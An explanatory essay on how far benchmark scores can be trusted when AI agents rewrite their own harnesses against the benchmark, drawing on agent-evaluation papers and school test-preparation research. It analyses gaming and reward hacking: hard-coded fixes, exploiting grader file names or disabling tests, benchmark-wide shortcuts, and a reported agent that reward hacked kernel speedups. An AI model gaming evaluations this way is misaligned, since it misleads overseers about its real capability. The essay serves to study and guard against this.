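# Should benchmark scores count when a system has optimized its own procedures toward them?

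## What is being scored when an agent takes a benchmark

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, edit files, look things up, and keep notes. Developers compare agents by running them on benchmarks, which are standard collections of tasks with an agreed way of checking the results. Engineers used to write and tune the software around the model by hand, but several research groups have now passed much of that work to AI systems. An agent takes a benchmark, studies its failures, rewrites its own instructions and tools, and takes the benchmark again.

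Suppose an agent revises its procedures and retakes a public benchmark twenty times, and its developers publish the best score. The score is accurate, since the agent did complete the tasks behind it, but a reader can't tell from the score alone why it is high. The agent may have become better at the kind of work the tasks represent, or only at these particular tasks, or it may have had one lucky run out of twenty.

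Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, describe a similar real system that typically tries about sixty versions of an agent's software over twenty rounds. In one experiment, they used the same 89 public tasks to guide the rewriting and to measure the result. They defended this by saying that they were treating the benchmark as a "discovery problem", where the aim is to find a configuration that does well on a hard and contested test, and that other teams already tune against that test by hand. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, object that the practice breaks the usual separation between training and test data. Judging between them requires knowing what such a score measures and how the rewriting works.

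### Tasks, graders and scores

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance. Each attempt at a task is a trial. A transcript, or trace, is the complete record of a trial, including every output, tool call and intermediate result. A good grader usually checks the state of the world after the trial, since the agent's account may be wrong. For example, if an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the grader checks for a reservation in the database.

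Much of the research on self-rewriting agents uses Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line, such as compiling a program or training a small model. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), version 2.0 has 89 hand-crafted tasks in fields such as scientific computing, security and system administration. Each task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated software environment where the agent works), a reference solution showing one valid approach, and a suite of tests. When the agent stops, the tests automatically check whether it completed the task, and it passes or fails.

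When tasks are graded pass or fail, the simplest score is the fraction solved. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), for example, the starting agent solved 21 of 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, a score of 58.33%. But a language model's output varies from run to run, so an agent that passes a task once may fail it the next time. Testers often run several trials per task and average the results. This average, called pass@1, estimates the chance of success on a single attempt, while pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each trial has a pass@3 of about 98%, but its chance of passing all three trials is about 42%.

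Even pass@1 scores vary too much between runs to justify the decimal places they are reported to. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 traces on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from software projects. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run.

### Model, harness and test conditions

An agent's harness is everything around a fixed model that shapes how it works on a task: instructions, tools, memory and control code. An "evaluation harness" is the separate system that hands out tasks and runs the graders, but "harness" alone means the agent's. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together.

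The harness can change an agent's score a great deal. Lee and colleagues list Terminal-Bench 2.0 results for several agents that all run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved 58.0% of the tasks with the Claude Code harness, 62.9% with Terminus 2, 75.3% with Capy and 81.8% with ForgeCode, although Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the ForgeCode result from its public code. Even without ForgeCode, the scores differ by up to 17 points, while the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) stay the same. For this reason Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports Terminal-Bench results for combinations of model and agent software.

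Test conditions also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that kept the Claude model, the harness and the Terminal-Bench tasks constant and changed only the computing resources, in six steps from strict limits to none. Success rates were 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra memory mostly prevented crashes, and scores varied no more than expected from noise. Beyond that, agents began to succeed with approaches that tighter limits had ruled out. For example, on a task that requires fitting a statistical model, some agents begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which works with generous memory but crashes the container under strict limits. Others write the mathematics from scratch and pass either way.

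The tasks themselves also contain mistakes. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. The instructions for one task had called for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests were written for Spark SQL, a different dialect. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most from the repairs, at 12.1%, with no change in its ability. Version 4.0 later introduced version numbers that show users which old results they can keep. A change in the first digit means the agents' working conditions or tasks have changed, so everyone must run the test again. A change in the second means only the graders have changed, so regrading old trials is enough.

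A gain from rewriting the harness is therefore interpretable only if the model and the conditions stay fixed. Some developers enforce this. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets its rewriting agent edit only the harness files, so the agent cannot easily raise the score by disabling the grader, swapping in another model or increasing the model's reasoning budget.

### The self-optimization loop

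In self-optimization, an AI system repeatedly revises a harness, guided by scores or other feedback from benchmark tasks. The tasks that provide this feedback form the search set. The executor is the model that works on the tasks inside the harness, and the proposer is the model that edits the harness. One model may fill both roles, in which case the agent rewrites its own procedures. A stronger model may also edit the harness for a weaker one, and then some of the stronger model's knowledge can affect the score through the harness it writes.

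The usual loop runs as follows:

1. The executor attempts the search tasks inside a starting harness, H₀. The grader scores each attempt, and the system stores the traces.
2. The proposer reads the scores and traces, looks for the causes of failure, and writes an edited harness, H₁. Some systems have it write several candidates at once.
3. The executor attempts the search tasks inside the new harness, and the grader scores it.
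4. The new scores and traces join the record, and the proposer begins its next edit.
5. After a set number of rounds, the system keeps the version with the highest score on the search set.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, put this in symbols, which reduce to a simple form. Write r(x, H) for the grade on task x when the executor works inside harness H: 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, or a fraction if there are several trials. The score of H on a set of n tasks is the average grade:

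S(H) = (1/n) × the sum of r(x, H) over all n tasks

After twenty rounds with one new version each, there are 21 harnesses to choose from. The selected one, written Ĥ, is

Ĥ = the version among H₀, H₁, …, H₂₀ with the highest S(H) on the search set

and the reported gain is S(Ĥ) − S(H₀).

Under these definitions, every task counts equally, so each task on an 89-task benchmark is worth about 1.1 points, and an edit that gains two easy tasks but loses a hard one raises the score. The gain on the recorded search scores can never be negative, because H₀ is one of the candidates. Twenty rounds of useless edits would produce a gain of zero at worst, and probably a small positive one, because picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to select one that was raised by luck.

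Lin and colleagues' system is an example of this loop, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in every role. They gave the starting harness only one tool, for running shell commands, so that later components would be kept only if they helped. In each round, the executor attempted all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 at least twice, with an hour allowed per task. A debugging agent condensed the traces, which ran to millions of words, into a report on each task. The proposer then edited the harness and predicted which tasks each edit should fix and which it might break. The system compared these predictions with the next round's results and reversed the edits that had failed. Ten rounds took about 32 hours. The best version scored 77.0%, up from 69.7% at the start, a gain of roughly six or seven tasks out of 89.

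Lin and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to get feedback, choose which version to keep and produce the published score. They also ran the finished harness on other tasks and models. Experiments of that kind are needed to tell whether such gains transfer, because the search score doesn't measure this. Developers do enter these harnesses in public competition, though. An entry called NexAU-AHE, apparently named after the software framework and the method of Lin and colleagues, is first in a Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranking from the data company Snorkel AI.

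How much the proposer can learn about individual tasks depends on the feedback it gets. A bare score of 62 out of 89 carries very little information. A trace may contain the full text of the task, the agent's wrong turns and its error messages. In the most demanding setting of Lee and colleagues, the proposer consulted a median of 82 files per round, and a single evaluation could generate up to ten million tokens (word fragments) of material. With this detail, the proposer can see why a version failed and repair it intelligently, but it would also be able to write rules that fit only one task.

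Some systems don't select by search score alone. Lee and colleagues' system can return a range of harnesses that trade accuracy against the amount of text the model must read. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) ranks versions by a weighted sum of benchmark performance (half), cost (a quarter) and running time (a quarter). Selecting by search score alone is still the standard rule and the simplest to analyze.

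### Search, validation and held-out tasks

Developers who want to learn more than they can from the search score need tasks that the loop has not used in the same way. They use a validation set to choose among finished versions, and the proposer does not see its tasks in detail. In some of their runs, for instance, Ding and colleagues gave the proposer each version's average validation score but hid the traces and the results on individual tasks. A held-out set consists of tasks that played no part in making or choosing the harness.

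*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* splits 89 Terminal-Bench tasks into 36 for development and 53 held out, with easy, medium and hard tasks balanced across the two groups. The research agent worked only on the 36 development tasks.

Whether a task is held-out depends on how it has been used. If developers run five finished harnesses on their held-out tasks and publish the winner, they have used those tasks as a validation set, even if the paper still calls them held-out. The same happens more slowly when a team checks its held-out score after each project and uses the result to guide the next one.

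The best argument for keeping a benchmark whole is that splitting it leaves fewer tasks to guide the search. With 36 search tasks, each one moves the score by almost 3 points, and the proposer sees fewer kinds of failure. Lee and colleagues gave this as a reason for using all 89 tasks, since the benchmark is small and expensive to run and a split would have weakened the search signal. They did split the problems when they had plenty: for a harness that retrieves solved examples to help with olympiad mathematics, they searched on 250 problems and tested on 200 others. The paper therefore reports some scores on tasks used in the search and others on held-out tasks, and a reader has to check which kind supports each claim.

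### What the loop may change

The earliest of these systems changed only the wording of instructions. *DSPy* (2023) lets developers write a chain of model calls as a program, and a compiler generates the prompts (the texts given to the model) in place of hand-written templates. In *GEPA* (2025), a model reads traces of earlier attempts, diagnoses the problems in words, proposes new prompts and combines lessons from the better candidates.

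Later systems let agents edit their own code as well. The Self-Improving Coding Agent of Robeyns and colleagues can edit its entire codebase, and the best version so far makes the next edit. The hope is that an agent that gets better at programming will also get better at reprogramming itself. The agent began with a tool that could only overwrite whole files, and soon wrote one that could change selected passages.

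Always building on the current leader can lead to a dead end, however. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore keep an archive of every version that still works and can still edit code. Any of them can become the parent of a new version, but those that score well and have few offspring are more likely to be chosen. Over 80 rounds, their agent changed its tools and workflow, and one change was to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, also grow a family tree of agents but choose parents differently. They argue that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform, so they judge it by the pooled results of its whole line.

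In the Meta-Harness system, the proposer is a coding agent running on Opus 4.6. It improves a separate agent by rewriting the Python program that controls what input that agent's frozen model receives. Lin and colleagues' loop covers seven types of component, including tool code, long-term memory and the settings of helper agents.

All of these prevent the agent from changing at least part of the improvement procedure. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the part that solves tasks and the part that makes edits into a single program, and lets the agent rewrite both. The agent can therefore change how it modifies itself, for example by adding a memory of earlier experiments. The underlying model, the evaluation procedure and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

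*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) lets the loop change the model as well as the harness. After each run, a feedback agent decides whether to edit the harness or train the executor's weights on the task's reward signal. Once the weights change, the difference between the first and last scores no longer reflects the harness alone, so *SIA* reports the best result from harness edits separately from the result of both together.

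## Telling preparation from tuning to the benchmark

The self-optimization loop keeps any version of a harness that raises the search score. One edit may make an agent check its work before submitting it, while another may store the answer to a single task, and both could raise the score by the same amount. Counting the first gain but not the second requires a rule for telling them apart. Educators have argued about such a rule for decades, because officials who judge schools by test scores put teachers in much the same position as the loop.

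### Test preparation in schools

Koretz (2008) explains the difficulty in *Measuring Up* with an imaginary vocabulary test. A magazine publisher wants to hire student interns with large vocabularies. The publisher can't test every word, so it tests applicants on 40 words of moderate difficulty, and the results are a reasonable guide to their whole vocabulary. If someone teaches each applicant those 40 words just before the test, scores rise, but they now mostly reflect who paid attention to the lesson.

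The 40 words were fine, and the applicants really do know them, but the words no longer represent the domain, which is the whole body of knowledge or skill that a test samples. Koretz calls this score inflation: a rise in scores without a matching rise in proficiency in the domain. He adds that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a test, not of the test itself. A good statistics exam supports conclusions about a student's statistics, but only weak ones about their mathematics in general. Benchmarks are samples too, and 89 command-line tasks have to represent a far wider range of work.

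Koretz distinguishes seven types of test preparation. Teaching more effectively, teaching more and working harder usually produce real gains, at least if schools don't overdo them, while cheating never does. Reallocation, alignment and coaching are the difficult types because they can produce real gains, inflated scores or both.

Reallocation means shifting time and effort toward the material on the test. It inflates scores if the neglected material is also an important part of the domain. Alignment means matching lessons and tests to official standards, and Koretz considers it a form of reallocation. Coaching focuses on small details of the test, many of which have nothing to do with the subject. For example, some test-preparation books teach students to eliminate wrong answers, which helps only on multiple-choice questions. If a student "solves" equations this way, the score overstates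 their knowledge of equations. Coaching can therefore make scores overstate how well students know even the tested material, whereas the applicants who learned the 40 words did know those words.

However, a little coaching can make scores more accurate. Young children who have never filled in a machine-scored answer sheet may lose marks for reasons unrelated to what they know, so it makes sense to show them how.

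Mehrens (1989), in *Preparing Students To Take Standardized Achievement Tests*, describes a continuum that he developed with Kaminski:

1. Teach the school district's objectives without looking at what the tests measure.
2. Teach test-taking skills.
3. Teach objectives chosen by looking at a variety of standardized tests.
4. Teach objectives that match those of the test the students will take.
5. Teach those objectives in the same format as the test questions.
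6. Practice on a published parallel form of the test.
7. Practice on the test itself.

Mehrens and Kaminski say that general teaching is always ethical and that practice on the test or a parallel form never is. They put the boundary somewhere between points 3 and 5 on their scale, depending on what people want to infer from the scores. If parents want to know how well their child will do at another school next year, which depends on a broad range of skills, Mehrens draws the line before teachers start matching lessons to one test's objectives. Someone who only wants to know whether students have mastered those objectives could allow more preparation.

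Popham proposed two standards for test preparation in *Appropriateness of Teachers' Test-Preparation Practices* (1991). It should not violate professional ethics, and it should not raise scores without also raising mastery of the domain. He approved of brief lessons in general test-taking skills and of practice with several question formats. He rejected practice on current or old forms of the test, and practice that uses only the test's own format. For instance, if a test presents addition problems in vertical columns, students who practice only with columns are less likely to be able to apply what they have learned to other formats.

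Popham also gave brief descriptions of the two standards to 172 teachers, administrators and school board members and asked them to judge the same practices. Nearly all accepted the practices he approved of. But 52% to 83%, depending on the group, also accepted having students practice only in the test's format, and 6% to 36% accepted practice on items copied from the current test. People given the same standards still disagreed about particular cases.

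### Checking gains against a different test

Kentucky became one of the best-known cases of score inflation. In the early 1990s, the state attached rewards and penalties for schools to a new test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). Education Week (1994) reported that schools whose scores fell at least five points below their 1992 baseline would eventually be labeled "schools in crisis". Outside educators would run them, and their students could transfer to other schools. Scores rose quickly, and one official spoke of "huge score gains" and expected many schools to avoid penalties.

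Better teaching, which the reform was meant to encourage, could have caused these gains. If so, students should also have improved on other tests of the same subjects. But according to Education Week (1998), several researchers asked why the gains did not show up on tests such as the ACT, a college entrance exam. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Barron compared KIRIS with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Schools face no rewards or penalties for their NAEP results, so teachers have little reason to prepare students for it. Koretz later wrote in Education Week (2008) that some of the most serious examples of score inflation in the research literature came from KIRIS.

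Many of the teachers seem to have suspected this. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* that teachers attributed their schools' initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills. Comparing scores with those on a second test has remained a standard method. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* applied it to another state, and Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) still compare trends on state tests with trends on NAEP.

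The National Academy of Sciences' *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) explains how a good measure can stop working once people aim at it. High scores may at first go along with good performance overall, but the additional things people do to raise their scores may not improve performance at all. Incentives therefore depend on whether score and performance are correlated "at the margin", meaning whether those additional efforts improve both. Similarly, a benchmark could rank hand-written agents correctly, yet the next twenty edits, each chosen because it raised the score, might not make an agent better at its work. The Academy concludes that the effect of incentives has to be measured with other tests, which should not be designed to mimic the one with consequences attached.

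Phelps rejects the usual explanation for score inflation, which is that high stakes cause it. He cites John Cannell, a doctor who discovered in the 1980s that every US state using nationally normed tests claimed to be above the national average. Cannell blamed cheating and lax security, and Phelps points out that those tests had no stakes. Phelps and Koretz disagree about what causes inflation, but both accept that it can happen.

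The disagreement matters for benchmarks because, if poor security is the main cause, hiding the test tasks should fix most of the problem. But Koretz argues that people can prepare in ways that inflate scores if a test's content, format, style or scoring is even somewhat predictable. On that view, an agent could inflate its score on hidden tasks if they resemble the public ones closely enough.

### Five ways to draw the line

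Good intentions can still produce a misleading score, so intent is an unreliable criterion here, even though people use it to distinguish cheating from honest effort. Popham's *Teaching to the Test?* (ASCD, 2001) describes a fictional teacher, Dee C. Ving, who copies parts of a national test and drills her students on the questions or close variants of them. Her previous class averaged the 45th percentile, and this one averages the 83rd. Even if she believed she was helping, the scores would be weak evidence of what her students know.

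A teacher who cares only about rankings might still raise them by teaching better. In self-optimization, good and bad edits alike usually come from a proposer whose only objective is a higher score. Intent therefore does not help a reader interpret the result, though it may help decide who deserves blame.

Disclosing tuning lets readers discount a score if they think they should, but an openly tuned score can still be worthless as evidence. It is therefore not enough to object only to secret tuning, as others would. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of simple games whose rules the player has to discover. The foundation published a harness that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that humans had made. Anyone can inspect this harness, but its score is no evidence of skill. A company may also have good commercial reasons to keep a generally useful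 harness secret.

A third possibility is to accept edits by human engineers and discount those by machines, or the reverse. Lee and colleagues point out that teams already tune against Terminal-Bench by hand, which is a good reason not to discount only the machine's edits. An instruction has the same effect on the executor whoever wrote it, and people can write shortcuts too.

Who wrote the procedures still matters. An automated proposer can read far more traces than an engineer and test dozens of versions, so it has more chances to find a quirk in the benchmark. And if developers present a score as evidence that an agent can improve itself, they should exclude improvements that humans made.

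It seems more promising to ask whether the agent or its developers saw the test answers, though this would miss agents that tune to a benchmark without seeing any. Mehrens and Popham both rule out practice on the actual test, and a score is hard to trust when the answers were already known. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of tuning without answers from OfficeQA Full, a benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents. About 58% of its questions mention a numerical scale, such as millions, and 95.2% of the statements in the documents that give a unit come directly before a table. A proposer could notice this and tell the executor to look just above a table whenever it needs a unit. That would work on most of the held-out questions too, but it might fail on documents that give their units in footnotes.

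The criterion can also exclude good edits. Suppose an agent sees the answer to a repair task it failed and concludes that it should have run the project's tests before submitting. Its next score on that task means very little, but the habit is sensible, and the developers can check whether it helps on other tasks.

The best way to tell preparation from tuning is to consider whether an edit would still help if the benchmark's incidental features changed. Zhu and colleagues distinguish between what a task requires and what one release of a benchmark happens to fix, such as file names, folder layout or the order of demonstrations. An instruction to keep an explicit unit for every number in a calculation uses information that the task requires, so it should still help if the developers changed the incidental features but kept the questions, answers and evidence the same. An instruction to look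 just above the table might not, because it relies on a correlation in this set of documents.

Zhu and colleagues express the idea as an equation. Let G_rel be the gain of the edited harness over the starting harness on the released benchmark, and G₀ the gain on an ideal version with the shortcuts removed. Then

G_rel = G₀ + Δ

where Δ is the part of the gain associated with the shortcuts. If an edited harness gains 10 points on the released benchmark but only 6 on the ideal version, Δ is 4. The comparison uses gains because changing the benchmark may also make it harder or easier for the starting harness. Zhu and colleagues have built a system that searches for revealing changes automatically.

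Tuning to the benchmark can then be defined as making changes that raise the score through features of the benchmark that the underlying task does not require. Some of these changes are task-specific shortcuts, such as a rule that recognizes one question and opens the right document. They work only on known tasks and fail on held-out ones. Others are benchmark-wide shortcuts, such as looking for units just above a table, which exploit a regularity that all the tasks share. These raise scores on held-out tasks too, so testing on held-out tasks won't reveal them.

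The choice of tasks is itself an incidental feature of a benchmark, so developers have to change the tasks as well as their presentation. If the publisher reprinted the vocabulary test in a different order and format, the applicants who had learned the 40 words would do just as well, and only new words would reveal the problem.

Which features are incidental depends on what the score is supposed to show. The usual position of the units is useful professional knowledge for an analyst who works only with Treasury documents, but it is an incidental feature of the benchmark for someone choosing an agent for financial documents in general. Mehrens makes the same point about inferences from school tests.

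Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every regularity in a realistic benchmark, so an edit that survives five changes might fail a sixth. The criterion is still more useful than the others because developers can test what an edit does without establishing anyone's motives.

### ARC Prize's two definitions of overfitting

The ARC Prize Foundation applies a stricter standard. It wants its official ARC-AGI-3 scores to reflect general intelligence, by which it means the ability to handle problems a system was not specifically designed or trained for. It therefore defines two forms of overfitting and tries to keep both out of those scores.

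Task-specific overfitting occurs when people create an agent with knowledge of the public games and then evaluate it on the same games. The definition covers both training on those games and using a harness written or configured by someone who knew them. This is broader than a ban on task-specific shortcuts, because even a sensible general edit counts as overfitting if the person who made it had seen the games. The foundation cannot ensure that designers ignored the public games, so it gives no official credit for scores on them.

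Domain-specific overfitting occurs when developers build an agent specifically for the kind of game in ARC-AGI-3. They might train it on many synthetic games like those, or give it a harness that contains strategies for them. An agent can be overfitted this way even if neither it nor its developers have seen any of the test games.

The definition of domain-specific overfitting also covers some edits that would still help if a benchmark's incidental features changed. For example, a harness might tell the model to begin each game by trying every control once and noting what moves. This advice would help even if the designers changed the colors, the layouts and the games themselves, because the games require exploration. The foundation would still object if someone had written the advice specifically for ARC-AGI-3, because it wants to know whether the model would think of exploring on its own,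 and a score achieved with the advice partly measures the intelligence of whoever wrote it.

The foundation supports its position with an experiment. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, the Duke harness, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

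The foundation concludes that performance on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones. But it also says the researchers worked from three games, and TR87 was not one of them. If that account is right, the harness helped enormously on one unfamiliar game and not at all on another. This is good evidence that gains from a harness can be very uneven, but weaker evidence that they don't transfer.

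Domain-specific strategies are also difficult to separate from general ones. The foundation itself points out that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, began as an outside harness around GPT-3. OpenAI later built the idea into its models. A rule that excludes harnesses will therefore sometimes exclude an idea that proves generally useful.

Removing the harness does not guarantee an unprepared model either, because domain-specific preparation can be in the model's weights, where it is much harder to see. While testing Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC benchmark, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning used the correct color for each number (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt had not mentioned the color code or the benchmark's name. The foundation took this as a strong sign that the model had been trained on ARC data.

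### Six edits to a repair agent

An invented example shows how these distinctions apply to more ordinary work. Suppose a benchmark consists of 100 software repairs from twelve open-source projects. For each repair, the agent receives a bug report and the project's code, and the grader runs hidden tests on the result. The agent first completes 50 repairs, then makes six edits to its own harness and completes 78. The table assumes that the gains from the edits add up, which they rarely do in practice.

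| Edit | Repairs gained | Helps on held-out repairs from the same projects? | Helps on other projects, with a new answer format and file names? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the project's tests before submitting | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Learns the answer format | 5 | Yes | No |
| Votes over ten attempts | 7 | Yes | Yes, at ten times the computing |
| Stores where the known projects tend to have bugs | 4 | Yes | No |
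| Hard-codes one fix | 1 | No | No |
| Exploits how the grader names its files | 5 | Yes | No |

Almost everyone would count the gain from running the project's tests. Careful engineers do this already, and it helps wherever a project has decent tests. The gain might be smaller on ordinary software, since benchmark designers may prefer well-tested projects, but the edit is still legitimate preparation.

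The hard-coded fix is at the opposite extreme. The agent recognizes one bug report and pastes in a stored repair. This task-specific shortcut is equivalent to practicing on the test itself, and it doesn't help the agent fix other bugs.

File names can create a less obvious problem. A grader might leave an empty file in each project, named after the part of the code that its hidden tests will check, and an agent might learn to start its search there. The agent would still have to write a working repair, and the trick would work on held-out tasks because the grader sets them all up the same way. But real bug reports don't come with such a file. If the designers gave the files random names, the gain would disappear, although the bugs would be no harder to fix. The agent would be using a benchmark-wide shortcut, whereas using the file names to find and disable the tests would be cheating.

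Learning the answer format is like showing children how to fill in the bubbles on a test. Suppose an agent submits whole files to a grader that expects a list of changed lines, so five correct repairs fail. The agent then edits its procedure to submit the list instead. This edit would stop helping if the format changed, so on a strict reading it counts as tuning to the benchmark. But the new score more accurately measures how many bugs the agent can fix.

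Rejecting the edit would be a mistake, but so would attributing the five extra passes to better repair skills. The simplest solution is to explain the format to the starting agent too. Its score then becomes 55, and the format no longer contributes to the gain. Some researchers go further and propose giving every system the same practice before comparing them.

Voting over ten attempts is a form of test-time scaling, raising a score by using more computing on each task. It would still work after any change to the benchmark's incidental features, so it isn't tuning under the criterion. But each repair now requires about ten times as much computing, and the starting agent might have gained just as much from voting over ten attempts. The extra computing may be worth paying for when a hospital has a dangerous bug in its software, but not when a company has thousands of minor bugs. People can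 reasonably credit the whole system with these seven repairs without accepting that the agent has found a better way to fix bugs.

People are likely to disagree most about the stored locations. The agent might have stored a note that date errors in one project usually come from a particular module. A human maintainer builds up the same kind of knowledge over years and is more valuable for it. If a company wants an agent to maintain these twelve projects, the four extra repairs are a real improvement. But if the projects are supposed to represent software in general, the notes resemble the lesson on the 40 words. They are true and help on the test, but they make the agent's performance there unrepresentative of its performance elsewhere.

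Someone who wants to know how much better the agent has become at repairing unfamiliar software with the same amount of computing might therefore credit only the six repairs that come from running tests. A company that maintains the twelve projects, uses the same answer format and can run ten attempts might credit 22 of the 28. Neither should credit the hard-coded fix or the use of file names. A held-out set from the same projects would have revealed only the hard-coded fix, which accounts for one point of the gain.

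### Learning before a test and during it

The repair agent made all six edits before its final scored run. If it had instead worked out the answer format from the error messages during that run, it would have shown an ability to adapt to something unfamiliar, even though the resulting knowledge could be exactly the same as the instruction in the edited harness.

Some benchmarks are designed to measure this kind of learning. In ARC-AGI-3, the player receives no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and how to win. The score for each level compares the number of actions the agent took with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. It is the baseline divided by the agent's number, squared, up to a cap. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the agent scores (10/100)², or 1%. Actions the agent takes to learn how the game works count the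 same as actions it takes to win.

Preparation can therefore distort these scores. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, and an unprepared agent takes 20, half of them to learn the rules. It scores 25%. If its harness already contains the rules, it can finish in 10 actions and score 100%, but it is no better at learning, which is what the level is supposed to test. This gives the ARC Prize Foundation good reason to be strict about preparation. Designers of a software benchmark can be less strict, because people who hire a programmer usually want someone who already knows how to program.

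Some methods combine both kinds of learning. In test-time training, a system adjusts its weights while it works on a task. On the original ARC-AGI puzzles, the system can learn from the few worked examples that come with each puzzle, which is learning during the test because every contestant receives them. The method reached 53.5% on the private puzzles in the foundation's 2024 competition. NVIDIA's winning team in 2025 combined test-time training with synthetic training data and scored 24% on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Practice on synthetic puzzles is preparation, and the final score does not show how much it contributed compared with test-time training.

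In the self-optimization loop, the agent works on the same tasks again and again, so nearly all of the learning reflected in its final score took place beforehand. The loop can also look like learning during a test because the agent improves while it works on the benchmark.

Developers who want to measure how well an agent learns could let it attempt each task only once, carry its notes forward to the next task, and count every result from the beginning. The repair agent's notes about the twelve projects would then be much less controversial, because it would have to gather them during the test and any repairs it failed along the way would remain in its score.

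## Which claim a score is meant to support

One reader could credit the repair agent with 6 of its 28 extra repairs and another could credit it with 22, and neither would be wrong. They agree about what the agent did but draw different conclusions from it, and a score can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. Koretz made this point about school tests when he called validity a property of conclusions.

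Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the idea to machine learning and put it in a short formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Drawing an inference from the measured performance of a set of systems requires assumptions that connect the two. If those assumptions are false, the inference can be wrong even when the measurement is accurate. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the inference precisely, listing the assumptions it needs, gathering evidence for and against each, and then narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports.

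Machine learning researchers normally use a system's score on test tasks to estimate its expected score on further tasks of the same kind. This inference requires three assumptions: the test tasks are independent of the system, which rules out using them to build it; they are independent random draws from the same population as the further tasks; and there are enough of them for the average to be reliable. Reporting a self-optimized agent's score on its own search set violates the first assumption. Not every claim depends on that assumption, but some depend on much more.

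### The system performs these tasks

If the developers of the repair agent claim only that this model, in this harness, completes 78 of these 100 repairs, self-optimization barely weakens the claim. They should run the finished harness again, in case the winning version scored well by luck, and state the conditions and the cost, but they don't need new tasks.

The cost of reaching a score can matter a lot. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) verified a harness from the company Poetiq that raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the price per task rose from $0.81 to $31. The system does solve 54% of the puzzles, but it costs about 38 times as much to run as the model without the harness.

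A claim of this kind is weak, because even a hard-coded fix counts toward it. But sometimes it is enough, as in a discovery problem, where the goal is the output itself and the system doesn't need to repeat the performance elsewhere.

RSA encryption relies on numbers that are each the product of two large primes. Anyone who finds the two primes can read the messages that number protects. Suppose a team and its coding agent work for months on a single such number and factor it. Anyone can check the result by multiplying the primes, so it makes no difference how narrowly the team and its agent aimed at that number.

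If the team then claimed that longer numbers were vulnerable too, this one result wouldn't be enough to support the claim, because the agent hadn't factored any of those numbers. The team would also need evidence about how quickly the required computation grows with the length of the number.

In a discovery problem, optimizing hard for a target is harmless only if people want the target itself. Multiplying the factors of a number checks exactly what the factoring was meant to achieve, but other discovery problems have looser checks. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents write kernels, small programs that carry out one calculation on a graphics chip. The agents could see how much faster each kernel ran on its own. The team then put the kernels into programs that train three kinds of neural network and measured how much of the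 speedup remained. By this test, their starting agent had reward hacked in 55% of 38 cases, meaning it had raised the measured speed without a matching gain in actual use.

Lee and colleagues also described their work on Terminal-Bench as a discovery problem, but the comparison with factoring is weak. Every Terminal-Bench task already has a reference solution, so nobody needs an agent to solve it. The search does discover a harness, which may be worth having, but mostly because people hope to use it on other tasks. It also shows that a fixed model can reach a certain score on these 89 tasks with some harness, which is a real finding provided the harness doesn't simply contain the answers.

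### The model is generally capable

When a system optimizes its own harness, the model's weights don't change, so if the edits add 28 repairs, the model is exactly as capable as it was before. Many readers nonetheless take a high score announced by a company as a sign of the model's general ability. The total doesn't show whether the edits removed an obstacle, such as confusion about the answer format, or supplied knowledge that the model lacked.

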